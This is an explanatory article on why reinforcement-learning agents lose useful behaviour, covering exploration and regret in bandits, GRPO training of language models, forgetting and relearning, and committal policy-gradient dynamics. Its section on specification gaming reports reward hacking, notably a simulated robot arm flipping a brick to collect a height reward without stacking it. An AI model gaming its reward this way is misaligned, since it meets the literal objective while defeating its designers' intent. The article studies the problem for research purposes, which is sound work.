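# How agents trained by reinforcement learning lose useful behaviour: narrowing exploration, specification gaming and forgetting

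## Background: how a reward-trained agent makes its own training data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Training then adjusts the agent so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, controllers for robot arms and, in recent years, language models that solve mathematics problems and write code.

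In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour produces the training data, whereas in most other machine learning somebody collects it beforehand. An agent that has settled on one way of earning reward tries other ways less often, and so learns less about them. As a result, it can lose useful behaviour that it found early on. The behaviour may just become rare, a trick that earns reward without doing the job may replace it, or later training may overwrite it in the agent's neural network. An example of a building with a few rooms can introduce most of the terms needed to explain how this happens.

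### An agent in a small building

Suppose the agent starts every attempt in a hall with two doors. The left door opens on a pantry, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The right door leads to a corridor with four more doors. One opens on a workshop that gives a reward of 3, and the other three open on empty cupboards that give no reward. Opening any of these four doors ends the attempt.

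A state is the agent's situation, here the room it is in. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here going through a door. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; in modern systems it is usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt, sampled from the policy. If the policy starts out picking doors at random, half of all rollouts end in the pantry, one in eight reaches the workshop, and the other three in eight end in a cupboard.

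The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it keeps following its policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general form as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

where π is the policy, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the corridor has a value of 0.75, because the agent finds the workshop one time in four. The pantry pays 1. So the best room in the building lies to the right, and yet an agent that opens corridor doors at random does better on average by going left. If the same agent learned to pick the workshop door every time, the corridor would be worth 3.

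### Once round the training loop

In each round of training, the current policy produces a batch of rollouts, and a reward function scores them. An update then makes the actions that scored well more likely, and the updated policy produces the next batch.

In the first 1,000 rollouts in the building, the agent enters the corridor about 500 times and reaches the workshop about 125 times. The average reward is 1 for going left and 0.75 for going right, so the update makes the agent less likely to go right. The update also makes it more likely to choose the workshop once it is in the corridor, and the outcome depends on which change is faster. Suppose the chance of going right drops to 10% while the choice in the corridor has barely changed. The next 1,000 rollouts then contain about 100 visits to the corridor and 25 to the workshop, which gives the agent a fifth as much evidence about the best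 room as the previous round did.

How often each state occurs when the agent follows its current policy is the state visitation distribution. It moves whenever the policy moves, and the reason is visible in the probability of a rollout. Leaving aside any randomness in the reward itself, this is

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The environment determines the probabilities of the starting state and of each next state, while the policy determines the probability of each action. The probability of a rollout is the product of these probabilities, so changing the policy changes how often different rollouts appear in the data, even if the environment stays the same.

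In supervised learning, by contrast, an image classifier trains on photographs that people labelled in advance, and a photograph it gets wrong stays in the collection and is used again. The label also gives the right answer, whereas a reward only rates the action the agent took. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, encountered a problem that a fixed dataset avoids while training a simulated robot arm: a network that has learned too little from its existing data goes on to collect worse data for the next round.

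Keeping old experience makes training less dependent on what the current policy does. On-policy training uses only rollouts from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Off-policy training can also use other experience, such as the actions of much older versions of the policy or of human demonstrators. This experience is usually kept in a replay buffer, a store of past steps (state, action, reward, next state) from which the training program draws random batches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the agent learns entirely from a stored dataset and collects no new experience.

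Reusing old experience can greatly speed up learning. Popov and colleagues varied how many batches their program drew from the buffer for each step the arm took. On the task of stacking a brick already in the gripper, one batch per step produced no visible progress after a million steps. With 40 batches per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps.

Off-policy methods can also differ from on-policy methods in which values they estimate. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, says that on-policy learning estimates values for the policy the agent is currently following, while off-policy learning estimates them for the best policy, whatever the agent is currently doing. In the building example, this changes the agent's decision. An on-policy estimate gives the corridor a value of 0.75, which favours the pantry. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, assumes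 the best available choice at every later step, so its estimate for the corridor moves towards 3 once the agent has found the workshop. Q-learning still requires data in which the workshop door has been opened at least once, by some agent or person.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

An agent can repeat actions that have earned reward (exploitation) or try others to learn about them (exploration), but it cannot do both with the same action. The simplest setting with this conflict is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The bandit has only one state, and the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and sees the reward it gives.

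*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The agent tries each arm once, then always picks the arm with the higher average reward so far, a rule called greedy choice. With probability 1/4, the first trial of arm 2 gives 0. The agent then switches to arm 1, whose average stays at 1/2, so it never tries arm 2 again and never corrects its estimate.

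The agent's chance of getting stuck is higher than one in four, because it can also stop testing arm 2 after a good start. For example, a reward of 1 followed by two zeros lowers arm 2's average to 1/3, and the agent stops choosing it. Including all such sequences, the chance of getting stuck is one in three, assuming the agent chooses arm 2 when the averages tie.

Regret measures the cost. It is the gap between what the best arm would have paid on average and what the chosen arms pay on average, summed over all rounds:

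$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where μ* is the average payment of the best arm and the other μ is that of the arm chosen in round t. The stuck agent loses 1/4 per round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds, and the total grows in a straight line for as long as it plays. Researchers count a method as successful if its regret grows more slowly than that, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

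The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. With a small probability ε the agent picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the best average. At ε = 0.1 with two arms, the arm with the lower average still gets 5% of the rounds, about 50 in every 1,000. An agent misled by a first zero needs only two rewards of 1 to bring the average of arm 2 up to 2/3 and switch back. After the switch, the agent still plays the worse arm in 5% of rounds, which loses it about 12.5 in reward per 1,000 rounds. With a fixed ε, regret therefore still grows linearly, but much more slowly. If the designer sets a smaller ε for longer runs, at the right rate, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 2/3.

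The stuck agent in the example above is one case of a more general failure. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when greedy choice fails, including cases where the agent knows something in advance about how the payments of different arms relate. Failure depends on what they call a decoy, a false picture of the payments that makes an inferior arm look best but is correct about that arm. An agent that believes the decoy pulls the inferior arm, sees the payments it expected, and has no reason to change its belief. In the example, "arm 1 pays 1/2 and arm 2 pays nothing" is a decoy. They proved that wherever a decoy exists, a greedy agent that starts with one sample per arm has some chance of choosing the inferior arm in every round from then on. They extended the result to reinforcement learning with many states.

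The chance may be very small, since its guaranteed minimum shrinks exponentially with the number of arms. Greedy choice succeeds where no decoy is possible. If the agent knew beforehand that the two average payments add up to 1.25, it could work out from arm 1 that arm 2 pays 0.75 on average, without pulling arm 2 again. So a lack of exploration does permanent harm when the actions an agent keeps repeating give it no information about the ones it has dropped.

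A bandit agent's estimate of an arm stays the same while the agent isn't pulling that arm. But a neural network uses the same weights for different situations, so training on one can make it lose what it had learned about another. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

### Specification gaming

In the building and bandit examples, more reward always meant a better result, but designers often fail to arrange this. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. It is also called reward hacking. An exploit is a particular behaviour of this kind, while the intended behaviour is the one the designer meant the reward to produce.

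Their first example is the robot arm of Popov and colleagues. The arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick, red in DeepMind's account, and place it on a second, blue one. It learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for the steps leading up to it. In the version they settled on, bringing the fingers to the brick earned 0.125, lifting it 0.25 and stacking it 1. In one earlier attempt, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm earned that reward by flipping the brick over, which put the bottom face on top, instead of picking the brick up.

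Popov and colleagues attributed the failure to measuring from the wrong point on the brick. In another of the failures they saw, the arm grasped the brick but never stacked it, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. The task was learnable, since policies from their finished set-up stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

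Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Conditions like these are easy to leave out. The researchers blame the specification for the result, not the learning algorithm, which worked as an optimiser should. They argue that better algorithms make careful specification more important, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. The training loop also matters, because an arm that spends its rollouts flipping bricks collects data about flipping bricks.

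### The same terms for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, its action is the next token, and a rollout is a complete answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else.

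Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) aims to fix this weakness. When the model solves a problem only once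 in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. The standard version of GRPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, also includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model.

GRPO is on-policy only in the looser sense. In practice, according to *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), the answers come from a slightly older copy of the model, and the algorithm corrects for the gap by weighting each token by its new probability divided by its old one. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. The correction can only reweight answers that the older copy wrote.

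Researchers test whether a model can still solve a problem at all by letting it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem with a 1% success rate has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. A model's coverage is the set of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. Average pass@1 can rise even as coverage shrinks. For example, if training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 60% to 95% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero, average pass@1 rises from 30.5% to 47.5%, while average pass@100 falls from about 82% to 50%.

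## What it can mean for an agent to lose a behaviour

Suppose the agent in the building has stopped visiting the workshop. It may still pick the right door when it is in the corridor, in which case changing only its choice in the hall would restore the visits. Or training may have changed its choice in the corridor too, and the agent would have to relearn it. Counting workshop visits can't distinguish these cases, because the count is zero in both.

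"Lost" can mean at least four things, and each has its own test. An agent can fail one and pass the others.

### Four senses of loss and how to test for them

An agent has dropped a behaviour if it no longer shows it unprompted. Researchers can test this by sampling rollouts and counting how often the behaviour appears. A count of zero doesn't rule out a rare behaviour. After 1,000 rollouts without a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The count also depends on how the agent picks its actions. If it always takes its most probable action, a less probable one never appears, even if its probability is 40%.

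Impairment means that the agent performs the behaviour badly even when a tester puts it in the right situation. In the building, a tester would start the agent in the corridor and count how often it opens the workshop door. Researchers run the same test in large environments by starting agents in states they rarely reach.

A bad score on this test can have a shallow cause, such as malformed output. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to repair software. Between steps 350 and 500, its mean reward on one set of tasks that it no longer trained on fell from 0.952 to 0.851. Some attempts failed only because the output was malformed or cut off, which automatically earns a reward of −1. These failures rose from 3 to 28 in 1,200 attempts. If a solved task earns 1, the 25 extra failures explain at most 0.04 of the 0.10 drop, so most of the loss had another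 cause.

A behaviour is out of reach if no prompt and no number of samples produces it. No test can establish this in the strict sense, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, so any answer would eventually appear. In practice, testers try other instructions, hints and worked examples, which researchers call elicitation. They draw many samples with each and report how many. They also have to allow for lucky guesses, since blind guessing succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

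Finally, training has erased a behaviour if relearning it takes as long as learning it did the first time. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trace this test to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who described in 1885 how people reacquire material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. The saving is

$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

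where each T is the number of training steps needed to reach the same score. A saving near 1 means that the skill comes back almost at once, and a saving of 0 means that the earlier learning no longer helps. The fairest comparison is with a network that had all the same other training but never had the skill. Otherwise a fast relearner may simply be a network that has learned a lot of related things.

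### Four hard cases

An agent that used to go to the pantry and now always goes to the workshop has dropped a behaviour. If it goes to the pantry again when somebody locks the door to the corridor, it is not impaired, and few people would call the change a loss. Somebody who learned to add on their fingers and now adds in their head is in much the same position.

A skill is harder to judge when it is intact but the agent never gets to use it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, trained an agent to play *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck over several hundred decisions. The agent took a card called Forgotten Ritual in three of every four opportunities, because playing it gave energy, which is needed to play other cards. The game's developers then weakened the card so that it gave energy only if the player had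 removed another card from the fight in the same turn. After about 35 million decisions of further training, the agent took the card half as often, and soon it stopped altogether. Wang and colleagues then restored the old rule and offered the agent the card 156 times, but it never took it.

The agent had dropped the card, but it could still use it once the card's condition was met. The researchers also set up fights under the new rule in which the agent held both Forgotten Ritual and a card that could satisfy Forgotten Ritual's condition. The agent seldom made the enabling move itself, but when the researchers made that move for it, it often played Forgotten Ritual next.

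Suppose a language model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. By the formula for pass@k, 100 attempts find the solution about 1% of the time and 10,000 attempts about 63% of the time. It takes roughly 30,000 to reach 95%. Someone with a reliable checker and a large budget can still get the solution, but for further training it is nearly gone. With GRPO and groups of eight answers, only about one group in 1,250 contains a correct answer and so gives the model anything to learn from. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a policy no longer samples any correct answer and can't regain the ability, because recovery would have to start from a correct sample.

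In the last case, later training has overwritten a skill, but the network relearns it in a tenth of the time it originally took, a saving of 0.9. The skill is gone for anyone using the network, but the loss may matter little to its developer, provided that the developer notices it and still has something to retrain on.

### Useful for what?

Whether any of these losses matters depends on what the behaviour was useful for. It may have helped the agent earn reward or served the designer's aim, and these can differ. For example, a robot arm that had begun to lift bricks and then switched to flipping them over, the exploit from Popov and colleagues' experiments, could earn just as much reward while doing less of what its designers wanted. A behaviour that is useless now can also become useful for a later task, because the rules change or because something harder builds on it. Some behaviour,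 such as the agent's visits to the empty cupboards, serves no purpose by any standard, so losing it doesn't matter.

One could object that if an agent's job is to earn reward, it loses nothing by giving up behaviour that earns less. This is partly right. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, where the agent sees the full state and the rules stay fixed, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Continuing to use a second-best behaviour also lowers the average reward. An agent that still goes to the pantry in one rollout out of ten, for example, averages 2.8 instead of 3. A network also may not be able to store everything. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting, even when the model keeps practising on old data.

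I think the objection holds for the pantry, but it assumes that the agent has ranked its options correctly.

The bandit agent gave up the better arm after an unlucky zero, and the agent in the building can turn away from the corridor before it has learned which door to open. In both examples, the abandoned behaviour has earned less reward so far but might earn more in the long run.

A rising average can also hide the loss of behaviour that was earning reward. Shen and colleagues measure this with what they call unrecovered loss, the gap between the best success rate a model has ever had on a problem and its rate now, averaged over problems:

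$$F(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_{\tau \le t} m(q,\tau) - m(q,t)\right]$$

Here m(q, t) is the success rate on problem q at checkpoint t. Suppose a model goes from 20% to 90% on one problem and from 60% to 30% on another. Its average rises from 40% to 60%, and its unrecovered loss is 15 percentage points. Training on the first problem damaged the old behaviour on the second without replacing it with anything better.

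In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) accept part of the objection, arguing that a definition of forgetting must not count justified changes of belief. But they separate forgetting from task performance, since a learner can "lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in performance". On their view, steady reward does not prove that an agent has kept what it knew.

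Evidence from the card game supports both sides. Weakening the card Forgotten Ritual lowered the agent's win rate by about ten percentage points, and three to five hours of further training restored it. The retrained agent had given up the card, but when Wang and colleagues returned it to the old version of the game, it won as often as a copy that had stayed on that version.

The agent coped less well with the next update, which rebalanced 40 cards belonging to one character. Its win rate with that character fell from 55% to 21%, and after 300 million more decisions it had regained only 10 of the 34 points. It still almost never took eight of the 12 cards that the update had strengthened, all of which it had ignored before. These cards show how an agent can miss an improvement in something it has stopped trying, though they may not explain the slow recovery, since so much else had changed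 at once.

### Erased or hidden?

When an agent stops showing a skill, its network may still hold most of what the skill requires. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) gave early evidence of this. Hinton and Plaut trained a small network on 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then on five new pairs, which disturbed the old ones. They then retrained it on some of the original pairs. Early in this retraining, the original pairs they left out improved almost as much as those they included, even when they included only ten. Each pair depended on many of the network's weights, so correcting a few pairs moved the weights back towards values that suited all of them. The experiment didn't measure relearning time, but it shows one way that relearning a skill could be faster than learning it the first time.

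Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined whether small language models keep old skills after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. The researchers arranged some of the data so that the two counts always differed by the same number, which let the model keep its old counting and add a constant. They called a small addition like this a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons could undo it, and retraining on the original task restored the old skill within a few steps. The tasks were artificial, but the researchers found similar results in models trained on simple stories.

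In a cleaner test, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to memorise facts about 100,000 invented people and answer questions about them (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*). They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining contained none of the facts in the test, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. Copies taken during the first 150 steps of the new training scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%. The model had kept the facts but could no longer use them to answer questions, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

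What hides the facts? Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found one mechanism. Questions about different people have a lot in common, so an update for one fact also moves the network's internal states for the others. In a simplified model, the state h of an old fact moves at a rate of

$$\dot{h}_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

where α measures how much the questions share and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Every old fact gets the same push, towards the answers that are common in the new data. The old answers stop coming out, but the differences between the old facts survive. The network also rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large common shift drowns out what is specific to each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way as well, and training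 partly reverses it.

As a result, recall of old facts collapses, recovers and then slowly erodes. Palit and colleagues also saw this sequence in a language model with about a billion parameters, where recall recovered even though the model was training only on new facts about invented people. When the new facts concerned real products and their makers, recall never recovered by itself. Even then, removing the largest component of the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

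Only the slow erosion destroys the skill, and Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how far it lags behind the change in behaviour. They trained networks on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. Soon the networks hardly ever produced the other three, but they could still interpret them in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training steps. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a third makes the change in behaviour take about three times as long and the erosion about nine times as long.

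Luo and colleagues also tried to bring the deleted expansions back. Prompts full of them failed because the networks read the prompts correctly but continued almost entirely with the expansions they had kept. Retraining worked better. In the one run they tested, a network in the period between the two changes relearned three of the grammar's four levels faster than a new network learned them. It relearned the lowest level more slowly than a new network did, even though it still represented that level internally, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. So even if relearning a skill takes as long as learning it from scratch, or longer, the skill may not have been erased.

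Long retraining on another task can leave very little of what a model first learned. Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognition models on German, switched them to French, and later measured how fast they relearned German. After the switch, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what the models scored when the audio was scrambled. When relearning German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only ever learned French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. This advantage was real but small, and it came mainly from the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound. The German training had also been fairly short, so the models had less to retain.

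All of these experiments used supervised training, in which the data supplies the right answers again as soon as retraining begins. But an agent in reinforcement learning has to try the behaviour before it can relearn it. This may not be much of an obstacle in simple grid worlds. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that alternated between crossing a walled grid and an empty one. In all ten runs they forgot how to cross the walled grid and relearned it each time, and in six of the runs they took longer to forget it as training went on.

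The agent took much longer to return to Forgotten Ritual than it had taken to abandon it. After Wang and colleagues restored the card's old rule, the agent left it alone for about 200 million decisions. It began to take the card again through the few occasions when the game itself put a copy into its hand. After 400 to 500 million decisions it was taking the card about half as often as it once had, which made rediscovery more than ten times slower than abandonment. This ratio doesn't measure savings in Ebbinghaus's sense, which would compare relearning the card with learning it the first time. For much of the delay, the agent had almost no experience of the card to learn from.

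## How rewarding success narrows what the agent tries

The standard update causes delays like the card-playing agent's slow return to Forgotten Ritual. We can derive this by considering a single decision.

### The gradient for one decision

Most policy networks end in a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Each action a has a score θ(a), called its logit, and the policy picks the action with probability

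$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta(b)}}$$

Raising one logit makes that action more likely and takes probability from the others in proportion to what they have:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(b)\left(\mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a)\right)$$

where the indicator is 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. The average reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b). Its derivative is therefore

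$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \sum_b r(b)\,\pi(b)\left(\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)\right) = \pi(a)\left(r(a) - J\right)$$

A policy gradient method moves each logit by this amount times a learning rate. The difference r(a) − J is the action's advantage, and its sign determines whether the logit rises or falls. The factor π(a) scales the change, so a good action that the agent rarely picks has a small gradient.

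Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 and another gives 3. If the agent picks each half the time, the average reward is 2. The gradient for the better door is its probability times its advantage over that average, or 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the agent picks the better door only 1% of the time, the average falls to 1.02 and the advantage nearly doubles to 1.98, but the gradient is about 0.02, 25 times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that follows the exact gradient takes about 33 updates to raise the better door's probability from 10% to 50%. Starting from 1% it takes about 270, and from 0.1% about 2,500.

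A real agent can't compute this gradient, because it only sees the rewards of actions it took. It estimates the gradient from samples instead. After sampling action a′, it changes each logit by

$$\Delta\theta(a) = \eta\,\left(r(a') - b\right)\left(\mathbb{1}[a=a'] - \pi(a)\right)$$

where η is the learning rate and b is a baseline, a reference level that the program subtracts from the reward. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the average update, which is η times the gradient above. For a rare action, though, that small average is made up of many rounds in which its logit barely moves and a few in which it moves a lot. When the agent does open the 1% door, the door's logit gets 99% of the full correction. The trouble is that this happens once in a hundred tries.

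### Actions missing from the sample

If an action has probability w, a single rollout misses it with probability 1 − w, and a group of G independent rollouts misses it with probability (1 − w)^G.

| Probability of the action | Missing from 8 rollouts | Missing from 16 | Missing from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

An action can also lose probability in a round where it isn't sampled. Suppose a language model gives a common correct answer 90% of the time, a wrong answer 9% and a rare correct answer 1%. If a group of sampled answers contains only the common answer and the wrong one, the update might raise the common answer's logit by 0.1 and lower the wrong answer's by 0.1. The total chance of a correct answer then rises from 91% to 92.5%, while the chance of the rare correct answer falls from 1% to 0.92%. The rare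 answer becomes less likely without being penalised, because its logit stays the same while the common answer's rises, and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

How often does an update miss a rare solution in this way? GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so the group must be mixed and must also lack the rare solution. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out the probability for a group of N rollouts:

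$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Here μ is the chance of any correct answer and τ the chance of the rare correct kind. The formula takes the share of groups without the rare kind and subtracts those that are all correct or all wrong. With μ at 50% and τ at 1%, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 28% for groups of 128. The model often learns nothing from very small groups, which protects the rare solution. Very large groups usually include it.

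Plyusov and colleagues found a similar dip when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Average pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32, while pass@1 rose steadily with group size, from 36.2% to 39.2%. They treat the match as qualitative because μ and τ differ between prompts and change during training.

### How an early success can trap the agent

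An agent can also reinforce a bad action just because it sampled it, if the baseline is below that action's reward. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the baseline is −1. Pulling the worse arm gives 0 − (−1) = +1, so the agent becomes more likely to pull it again. The better arm gives +2, so the agent should come to favour it on average, but a few early pulls of the worse arm can make the agent try the better one too rarely to learn to prefer it.

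Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, ran this bandit with natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax, the rescaling cancels the factor π(a). With exact gradients, each logit rises by ηr(a), so a rare good action catches up quickly. With sampled actions, the chosen action's logit changes by η(r(a) − b)/π(a) and the other logits don't change. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5% ended on the worthless arm with the smallest of three step sizes, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

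Researchers usually choose baselines to reduce the noise in the updates, so Chung and colleagues tested whether noise explained the failures. They used three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the agent with less than a 1% chance of picking the best. They compared two baselines that give the updates the same variance, one set 0.5 above the least noisy baseline and the other 0.5 below it. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 arm, while all 15 with the higher one found the best arm. Some runs with the least noisy baseline also settled on the 0.7 arm, and the researchers proved that a noisier baseline can guarantee success where the least noisy one can fail.

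Under a low baseline, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which they call committal behaviour. A high baseline slows learning by making the agent less likely to repeat an action it has just tried, but it also makes the agent less likely to get stuck.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a number, the committal rate. Imagine that an agent samples the same action a at every step. The committal rate measures how fast the probability of everything else shrinks:

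$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\left[1-\pi_t(a)\right] < \infty\right\}$$

If the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

A calculation shows why the dividing line is 1. Suppose the agent's chance of trying something else in round t is 1/(t+1). Its chance of repeating the same action through T rounds is then 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T+1), which equals 1/(T+1). This goes to zero as T grows, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance of trying something else is 1/(t+1)², the product approaches 1/2, so the agent has a 50% chance of repeating the action forever. If the chance of trying something else starts at 1/2 and halves every round, the agent has a 29% chance of repeating the action forever.

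Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of 1 and converges to the best action. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate, and with sampled data it can settle permanently on any action. With exact gradients, however, natural policy gradient does better, closing the gap to the best reward exponentially fast, while the plain gradient closes it only at a rate of 1/t.

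They also proved that this is a real trade-off. An algorithm can either reach the best action with certainty, at a rate no faster than order 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of never reaching it. The result covers algorithms that have the same committal rate for the best action and at least one worse action. An algorithm given the best action's reward in advance could avoid the trade-off.

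GRPO descends from PPO, which is related to natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues use their result to explain why the outcome of training depends so much on the random seed. They suggest running several copies and keeping the best. If each run has a 22% chance of failing, the chance that five independent runs all fail is about 1 in 2,000.

These theorems make the strong assumptions that there is only one state, the rewards contain no noise, and every reward is positive. The last assumption matters because, without a baseline, the agent then reinforces every action it takes.

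*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) relaxes some of this by allowing noisy rewards. It uses the policy's current average reward as the baseline, so sampling an action with a below-average reward makes that action less likely. Natural policy gradient then converges to the best action with probability 1, at a rate of order 1/t. But the proof sets the baseline and the step size from the true average rewards, which a real agent has to estimate. For the plain softmax gradient, *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) relies on a related guarantee that an agent with bounded updates will sample every action infinitely often with probability 1.

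Something that happens "infinitely often" can still take a very long time to happen. With exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues show that the remaining gap after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 10%, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 5,000 updates. If c is 1%, the same guarantee takes 500,000 updates.

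### Equally good actions

The same loop can remove one of two equally good actions. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 20% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. A correct answer earns 1, so both methods have an advantage of 0.5, but their gradients are 0.15 and 0.10. With a learning rate of 1, the ratio of their probabilities grows from 1.5 to 1.58 in one update, and the next update increases it further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback step by step, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that the gap between equally rewarded options always widens when a model is a softmax mixture of fixed policies.

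d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, show that in an idealised model the most probable correct method ends up with all the probability. The reward doesn't ask for this, since any mixture of correct methods earns the same. Under the exact natural gradient both logits would rise equally and the ratio would stay at 1.5, so the widening comes from the update rule.

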